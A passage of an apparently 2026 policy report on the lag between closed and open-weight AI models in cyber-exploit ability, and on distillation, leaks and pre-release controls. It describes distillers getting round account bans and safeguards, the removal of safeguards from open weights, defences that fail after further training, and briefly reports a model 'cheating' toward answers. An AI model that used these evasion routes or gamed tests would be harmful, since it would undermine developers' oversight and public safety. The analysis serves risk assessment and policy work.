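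Two other measurements suggest a longer lag than Anthropic's comparison does. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many benchmarks, and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted from GLM-5.3's release, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That would make the lag on long attacks up to eight months.

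These results don't necessarily conflict. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits for known flaws but to be weaker at planning and carrying out a long attack. The rest of the difference may arise because lag estimates are unstable after a jump in capability. Five months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for one important skill, and five to eight months is a safer estimate for cyber ability as a whole.

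GLM-5.3 is also easier to run than K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's. Even at two bytes per weight, it takes up 640 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight H200 chips. At $3.50 per chip-hour, the server costs $28 an hour, half as much as the smallest realistic setup for K3. Testers found that GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection against misuse.

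### What the tests leave out

The Japanese institute's evaluation shows how easily a tester can miss an ability. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 in its first run, far below GLM-5.2's 2.80. Staff found in the logs that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not earn points on them. They changed three settings in the software that passed messages to and from the model, mainly so that it could see its own earlier reasoning, and its score rose to 8.34. Earlier in October the institute had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but that conclusion was out of date by the end of the month.

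An attacker can keep making the same kind of adjustments until something works. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its staff did not try to get the best out of each one. This would make the true lag shorter than the measured one.

Memorisation, by contrast, may favour the follower. ExploitBench uses flaws that people have already found, fixed and in some cases written about, and a model released in August has had more opportunity to learn from those accounts than one released in April. Irregular examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of those runs, code that the model remembered from training had contributed to the answer. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, which makes it hard to know how much of the catching up is due to memorisation.

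Real attacks are also harder than these benchmarks. ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, while a real browser runs it inside a sandbox, which limits what a hijacked program can reach. The Last Ones has no defenders watching for intruders and does not penalise models for setting off alarms. ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find unknown flaws, but Z.ai has published some evidence on this, a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities found in 269 open-source projects.

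Price matters more to a small actor than to a state, and a lag in months leaves it out. When AISI compared models of similar ability, the open-weight ones were much cheaper:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 per task | GLM-5.2, $6.12 per task |
| Short tasks that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 per task | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $0.28 per task |
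| One full run of a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
| One full run of a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.19 |

The figures use the developers' advertised prices, so somebody running the weights on rented chips may pay more or less. A network run with Opus costs about 70 times as much as one with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far in each run. The Japanese institute spent an estimated $679 running all 41 ExploitBench tasks with GLM-5.3. The model reached the highest level of exploit on eight of them, at about $85 for each. A skilled person would charge far more for the same work, though these were old flaws and the model had access to the patches.

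CAISI and AISI also switched off some of the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the scores are for versions that the public never gets. A criminal with a normal GPT-5.5 account has to get past those safeguards, but anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can remove whatever safeguards it has. When Z.ai published the weights, it therefore increased what criminals could do by more than the scores imply.

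### How much of the delay the restriction caused

Most of the 143-day gap between 7 April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights would have existed without Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had sold the model to the public in April, as it sold its other models, the weights would still have been secret, and Z.ai would still have had to train a model of its own.

Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 gives a rough check on whether restricting access slowed open-weight developers. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.6 from February, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of similar cyber ability, followed about four months later. The public could not use Mythos Preview, and an open-weight model matched it at writing exploits after a little under five months. If the restriction had slowed open-weight developers a great deal, the second interval should have been much longer than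 the first. The two differ by about 12 days, which is less than the uncertainty in either measurement.

This comparison is limited because it involves two models tested in different ways. The lag had also been shrinking since 2025, so an open-weight match for Mythos Preview might have come even sooner without the restriction. Mythos Preview was also a bigger advance than Opus 4.6, and AISI warned against using GLM-5.2's short lag to predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jumps of April. If bigger advances normally take longer to copy, Z.ai was unusually fast, which makes it even harder to find a delay that the restriction caused.

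Limiting Mythos Preview's answers to approved users could have slowed rivals by making the model harder to distill. But the announcement may also have encouraged them by showing that a model could write exploits reliably. Nobody outside the companies knows how large either effect was.

The restriction mattered more directly to people who would have used Mythos Preview itself, through Anthropic's service. A small actor whom Anthropic refused had to find a substitute, and how long that took depended on their skill and needs. GPT-5.5 was available almost at once. It solved 70.5% of CAISI's capture-the-flag problems, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system, while Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. A criminal who could get past OpenAI's safeguards and did not need the most difficult exploits was delayed by a few weeks at most. Someone who wanted the full exploit-writing ability without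 a company watching had to wait close to five months, until late August, but most of that delay came from Anthropic keeping the weights secret, as it does with all its leading models.

Some attackers did not need a frontier model. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without one. The security company Aisle said its own AI tools were outperforming Mythos in several tests.

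The restricted release probably delayed open-weight developers by weeks, if at all. But while no equivalent was on sale, it kept the most capable exploit-writing model from ordinary customers, some of whom would have misused it. During that time, the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Restrictions of this kind seem to affect who can use a capability before it spreads more than how long it takes to spread.

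The June order had even less effect on the spread. It came four days before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, too late to have slowed or prompted the model's development. It lasted 19 days and applied only to Anthropic, while OpenAI's models stayed on sale, so it mainly delayed Anthropic's own customers. A Lawfare column argued that keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone to have one on their desk. The summer's events support that view if the aim is to keep the capability from small actors permanently. They are weaker evidence about whether a delay of a few months is achievable, because Z.ai and other developers needed that long whatever the government did.

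### Forecasts and later measurements

Few people in April gave a date by which an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected the ability to reach many other models "eventually", and Chmura expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months. The measured lags can stand in for a forecast. Adding AISI's lag for 2025, 6 to 10 months, to 7 April would have given a match between October 2026 and February 2027. The newer lag of 4 to 7 months gives August to November. GLM-5.3 came out in August, more than a month before the first range begins and near the start of the second.

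In June, Z.ai's founder predicted that an open-weight rival to Fable would appear by the end of the year. GLM-5.3 overtook Fable 5 on CyberGym in August, but CyberGym is a single test of finding flaws, so the result doesn't show that the two models are equal in general.

Measurements since September have confirmed GLM-5.3's ability more than they have changed the estimate of the lag. In late October it was still the strongest open-weight model that Irregular had tested, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that it trailed the leading models. The next comparison will be with Mythos 5, which was already in use when the Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June. If the lag is still 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar ability should appear between mid-October 2026 and mid-January 2027.

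## How know-how leaves closed AI developers

Z.ai matched Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits in less than five months without having its weights. A company like Z.ai can learn from a closed developer by training on answers from the developer's public service, reading its research, hiring its staff, or obtaining its files. Unless the weights leak, most small actors benefit only if that company then publishes its own model.

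### How distillation works

Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google researchers first developed distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition. In that version, a small "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns. If the teacher rates a photograph as 90% dog, 9% wolf and 1% cat, the student learns that this dog looks more like a wolf than a cat, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

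A hosted language model usually returns only text. The student's developer writes many prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as fixing bugs, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers that pass a check. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum over all the tokens in the saved answers:

loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is zero only if the student assigns a probability of 1 to every token the teacher wrote. The calculation is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning on text written by people.

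The most useful text is usually the reasoning the teacher model writes out before its answer. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved 0.8% of a set of primary-school maths problems before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning from three commercial models, it solved 52% to 55%. On harder competition problems, reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11% with answers alone to between 12% and 16%.

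The first result is less dramatic than it looks, because the student was probably learning to use abilities it already had. Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same small model solves more than 75% of the primary-school problems.

*Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026) describes three other uses of a teacher: inventing practice tasks, cleaning up training data and grading the student's own attempts. Grading matters because developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. A simple program can check a sum, but only a capable model can judge whether a large program has been converted correctly into another language. A student trained this way does more than imitate its teacher and can, in principle, overtake it on some tasks.

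Distillation does not provide the teacher's weights, its network design, chips, or the tacit knowledge of engineers who have run large training jobs. The student also needs a good base model, one that has finished the long first stage of training on general text. Safeguards don't transfer reliably either, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). But Anthropic found that distilling general reasoning can help a model with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about them.

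### The campaigns against Claude

Companies routinely distil their own models, and Toner describes academic use of other companies' models as largely accepted. The dispute is about companies that distil another provider's models secretly and against its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

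In June Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba. Lawfare gives the figures from the letter as 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report raised the total for Alibaba and gave figures for four other companies. The periods differ, so daily averages are easier to compare:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
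|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Not all of these exchanges were necessarily used for training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant. The report names two more companies without giving totals: SenseTime, which bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which ran a resale service through a shell company.

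American officials support the general accusation. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports that a White House memo in April described coordinated extraction through tens of thousands of accounts. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. They said Chinese firms had been targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

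In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data. The committees' investigators had consulted American AI developers, so the report is not fully independent confirmation of those developers' claims.

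China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs but accepted that web pages in its training data might contain some.

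### How much of the progress is copied

The scale of the campaigns is easier to judge in tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of similar length, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that the fine-tuning data for R1 contained only 6.4 billion. Alibaba's exchanges would be a small dataset for the first stage of training but an enormous one for the later stages.

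CNAS argues that even a third of the February total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". By its own figures, a third is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's share would have been 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

Nobody has measured how much the copying improved any Chinese model. As CNAS explains, a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't settle the question either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which may be the easiest abilities to distil but are also the most profitable to work on. CNAS infers that such competitive firms would not run these campaigns if they didn't work. That is reasonable evidence that distillation helps, but not that it accounts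 for most of the firms' progress.

There is good evidence for the opposing view that Chinese developers made most of their progress themselves. Chan told Congress that the shortage of chips has made efficiency central to their research, and presented distillation as another way to cope with the shortage. Moonshot, for instance, designed one of its models from the start to run on four-bit numbers, which makes it much cheaper to serve. China also has many researchers. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes.

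The two explanations are compatible. A company needs skilled staff and a strong base model to use copied reasoning, and copied reasoning saves those staff time.

### GLM-5.3's further training

GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain in the later stages of training alone. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning everything after the first stage. On ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within two hours each, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. (If the base is the same, GLM-5.3 also has GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters, not the 320 billion that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives, and at two bytes per weight it needs two eight-chip servers instead of one.)

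Z.ai's statement does not rule out copying, because distillation is used in these later stages. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice problems and had another American developer's best model solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable but stopped using it because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results.

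Anthropic also says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. If there were none, Z.ai matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits without copying it, by using the outputs of weaker or better-known models along with its own training. Keeping one model's outputs secret therefore protects its abilities for only a limited time if other developers sell models that are nearly as good.

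GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by only about ten weeks and used the same base model. Much of the difference between an ordinary open-weight model and a dangerous one was training data and methods. Chip controls affect these much less than they affect the training of a base model.

### Papers and people

For years, leading developers published most of their methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper. All eight authors had left the company by 2023, and several founded competitors. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't let employers enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a rival, so a developer there can stop departing staff from taking documents, but not from using their general skills at a rival.

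Closed developers have since published less. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training method. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

OpenAI's o1 is a fair test of this kind of secrecy. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 as the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in maths and programming, and published the weights and a paper on the method. After that, OpenAI's secrecy did little to hold anyone back. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation (training on the outputs of OpenAI's models), which DeepSeek denied. Either way, competitors had already learned from OpenAI's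 announcement that the approach worked, which is often the most valuable thing to know about a research project.

Publishing less also hinders researchers it is not meant to stop. University researchers can't check results or look for flaws in methods they haven't seen, and safety researchers outside the leading companies depend on the same papers as competitors do.

### Leaked and stolen files

The best-known leak of model weights happened in 2023. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. By mid-March a programmer had run the smallest version on a laptop. By then, Stanford researchers had also used distillation on that version, fine-tuning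 it for less than $600 on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The result behaved somewhat like a commercial chatbot.

In July 2023, Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2, the successor to the leaked model. The leak therefore gave the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early. Restricting the earlier model's files to approved researchers had delayed public access by a week.

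The better-documented cases since 2025 involve documents, code and access more than model weights. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers while working with Chinese technology companies. Such files can help a company build a data centre but are of almost no use to a criminal group. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, but not the weights of the model behind it.

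Small actors have found it easier to steal access to models. Anthropic's September report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such thieves can use a leading model at someone else's expense, but its safeguards still apply and the access lasts only until the provider notices.

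Developers have concentrated on protecting weights from non-state attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced security measures for this purpose, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, giving security staff much longer to notice.

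RAND's 2024 report on model weights concluded that no developer could yet reliably keep out the best state intelligence services, and that doing so would take years of work and government help. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of security for both weights and algorithmic secrets as medium, meaning that real-world use would still take significant effort. A state that stole weights would have good reason not to share them, so the risk to the public from small actors depends more on ordinary criminals, careless staff and customers who hold copies.

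### Account checks and hidden reasoning

Banning accounts has not stopped distillation. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened its checks on new accounts, yet the totals it reported were far higher by the summer, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Bans are also limited because no company sees all the traffic. CNAS points out that Amazon, which also offers Claude to its cloud customers, promises not to share their requests with model developers. Governments would have to weaken that promise, which protects customers' privacy, to give developers a full view.

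Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers somewhat less useful for training a copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test by Anthropic on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The drop of about nine points makes hiding the reasoning worthwhile, but the second model is still strong at programming.

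Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that newer measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The measures include stricter limits on who can retrieve a model's reasoning and a filter that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

These figures measure what Anthropic sees leaving its own service, so they do not show that any competitor's next model is worse. Research on other defences gives mixed results. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a way of rewriting a model's visible reasoning, which cut a student model's accuracy by up to 61%. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that defences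 that look strong straight after distillation often fail once the copier trains the student further, as a serious developer would.

Anthropic admits to some drawbacks. It turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and some developers had to rewrite software that uses Claude. The filter also wrongly blocks some harmless requests, though fewer than 0.1% of them. Hiding a model's reasoning also prevents outside researchers from studying how it reached a harmful answer.

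The larger problem is that distillers can switch to another teacher model, as Z.ai did when Fable's safeguards hindered it. Once one Chinese developer has trained an ability into its own model and published the weights, others can distil that model freely and legally. Anthropic's defences would be much more effective if OpenAI, Google and xAI had equally good ones, but until then, a company that still sells to distillers earns money from them.

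Congress is considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify and punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. The penalties would probably have a modest effect, since Z.ai released GLM-5.3 even after the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to it. Penalties might work better against the resellers, some of which need American payment and cloud services. A law that defined extraction too broadly would threaten university researchers and small companies that train on other models' outputs with permission.

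### How much time secrecy can buy

Keeping the weights secret protects almost the whole of the open-closed lag. Without that, LLaMA's lag was about a week.

Secrecy about outputs and methods protects much less. Z.ai took only slightly longer to match Mythos Preview, which distillers apparently never had access to, than to match Opus 4.6, which anyone could query. DeepSeek needed about as long to match o1, although OpenAI had hidden its method and full reasoning. These rough comparisons don't suggest that hiding outputs adds more than a few weeks of delay while other strong models are available to distill. If every leading developer defended its models as well as Anthropic says it now does, the added delay might be two or three months, but that is a guess because nobody has tried it.

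Just Security estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, partly because America has much more computing power. A competitor would be short of computing power whether or not it copied data, and even with unlimited copied data it would still need time to train.

Anthropic introduced its strongest defences between August and October 2026, too late to affect GLM-5.3. If open-weight models still haven't matched Mythos 5 at cyber tasks well after mid-January 2027, that would be the first sign that these defences slow anyone down. However, a shortage of chips or a decision by Chinese developers to stop publishing weights could produce the same result.

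## Open-weight models: what can be controlled before and after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see what people do with the model, ban a user, fix a weakness in copies already downloaded or take those copies back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 an update made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

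Many users lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards, but this offers only brief protection, because one skilled person can remove them and share the modified model. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts about 7,000 models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. The most promising controls therefore act before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

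Nobody can extract knowledge that a model never learned. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, the researchers first removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of technical terms, then used a small model to decide which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

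The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,500 books, whereas safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. A small actor would probably find it harder to collect that much specialised text than to pay for the computing.

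However, a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user supplies it in a prompt or through a search tool. The filter also removed many harmless documents. The models were tiny by current standards. Because larger models learn more from each document, Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether those models would need more extensive filtering.

Results from other models are mixed. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2025 that filtering cut a model's above-chance score on questions about dangerous weapons by a third without harming its useful abilities. OpenAI found that a filter had little effect on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering depends on how developers do it, but developers rarely publish how much they removed, which makes the results hard to compare. Developers may also find out only at the end of a long training run that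 a filter was poor, and then have to start again.

Filtering training data is probably better at limiting a model's biology capabilities than its hacking capabilities. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes models, argues that much of biology rests on specific findings that a model learns from particular documents. A model that writes exploits relies mainly on general programming skill, which its developer wants to keep. For example, Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but according to the model card, its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company extended the later stages of training. Filtering the data used in the first stage could not have prevented that without also removing much of what made the model a good programmer.

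### Training meant to resist modification

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards hard to remove from a finished model. In a method Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack is less effective. Other methods are meant to make a model "unlearn" a subject.

Neither approach is reliable yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a little further training often defeats current methods, and that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it. It also warns that the usual tests can make such safeguards look more durable than they are. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, so this is partly an admission by a publisher of open-weight models that the safeguards in its models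 won't last.

Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can only hope to make this expensive. Even that would help against small actors, who have less money and skill than a state. A developer might also confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the network and leave that part out of the published version. Researchers have so far shown this only in small models.

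### Testing the worst case

If safeguards won't last, a developer has to judge a model by what it can do without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers acted as a well-funded attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, and for hacking, they used capture-the-flag problems.

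The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. OpenAI concluded that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and that the best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss.

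This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, but OpenAI tested its own product, in only two fields, with 2025 methods. Somebody may find a better way to fine-tune the same weights in 2027, when it will be too late to withdraw them.

Thinking Machines used a similar test for its open-weight model Inkling. The company trained versions that comply with harmful requests, had four outside organisations test the model, and found no material risk beyond that of models people could already download. It argued that defenders already had to deal with models at least as capable.

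That argument is reasonable for one release but weaker for a series. Suppose every developer is willing to publish a model that scores up to three points higher than the best open-weight model on some dangerous task. After ten such releases, the best score could have risen by 30 points, though no single release raised it by more than three. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend.

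A strict version of the rule would have stopped GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on ExploitBench than earlier open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in stages. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of writing exploits.

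The delay may have been slightly shorter than promised. noze, an Italian technology company, dates the weights to 25 August, while IT之家 reports that Z.ai announced their release on the evening of 28 August. Either way, the partners had about two weeks to find and fix flaws before anybody could run the model privately. Those repairs lasted, but users could remove any improvement that Z.ai made to the model's refusals in the same two weeks. Axios notes that Z.ai admitted it would lose control of how people modified the model.

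The weights spread quickly. By 2 September, GLM-5.3 had about 94,000 downloads, and one set of compressed versions, which need less hardware, had about 75,000. Z.ai had also published GLM-5.3-Flash, a separate model with 321 billion parameters, which had more than 441,000 downloads. (GLM-5.3 is sometimes wrongly said to have 320 billion parameters, which is Flash's size.) Some of these downloads were probably repeats or automated, so the counts overstate the number of users.

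GLM-5.3's licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model. Its one unusual condition is that a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $10 billion in annual revenue. This covers the largest cloud companies and hardly anyone else. Flash has no such condition.

A licence can influence a company with lawyers and a reputation, but criminals can ignore it, and it may not restrain states either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited it.

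### Hosting sites and cloud companies

After release, the companies between the developer and the user have more control than the developer does. Most people find models through a few sites, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope. These sites can remove a model, require users to identify themselves before downloading it, or refuse versions with the safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions on an original model often disappear when people upload modified versions. Sites also can't stop people from sharing a popular model over file-sharing networks after it has been removed, as LLaMA's leak showed in 2023.

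Cloud companies matter more for the largest models, because few small actors own two servers with eight data-centre chips each. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. A company that runs the model itself and charges by the token can also block harmful requests, as closed developers do. But many businesses choose open-weight models so that no other company can read their data, and compressed or smaller models do not need the cloud.

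Developers can also mark their weights so that investigators can trace a modified copy to the original. Someone with enough skill can remove the marks, but they make anonymous misuse a little riskier, as Remote ID does for drones.

### What the law covers

American export law has a gap for open-weight models. Export controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 followed this principle. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted all open-weight models, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

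A company would therefore have needed a licence to send closed weights to many foreign customers, but not to post the same weights on the internet. The government had some reason for this choice, because no open-weight model was then as capable as the best closed ones. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, and its June 2026 order against Anthropic concerned closed models.

The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models. It exempts most of them from some paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw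 a model from the European market, though that doesn't delete the copies people already have.

GLM-5.3 may fall below the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations. A standard estimate multiplies the parameters a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token. Z.ai has not disclosed how much data it used for this model, but it trained GLM-5, an earlier model of almost the same size, on 28.5 trillion tokens:

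6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24

Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used almost that many for the smaller K2, so K3 is probably above the threshold. This estimate is rough because later training stages add more operations, perhaps a lot more. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities.

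The Act applies only in extreme cases to people who modify a model. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider if the modification takes more than about a third as much computing as the original training. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about safety and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Neither law bans open release, and the estimates above put GLM-5.3 and probably K3 well below California's threshold. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed stricter duties than SB 53, including maintaining the ability to shut down models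 under the developer's control.

Congress has focused on who uses Chinese models. The Republican chairmen of two House committees have recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open-weight models instead, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). This might protect government systems from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop criminals from downloading them.

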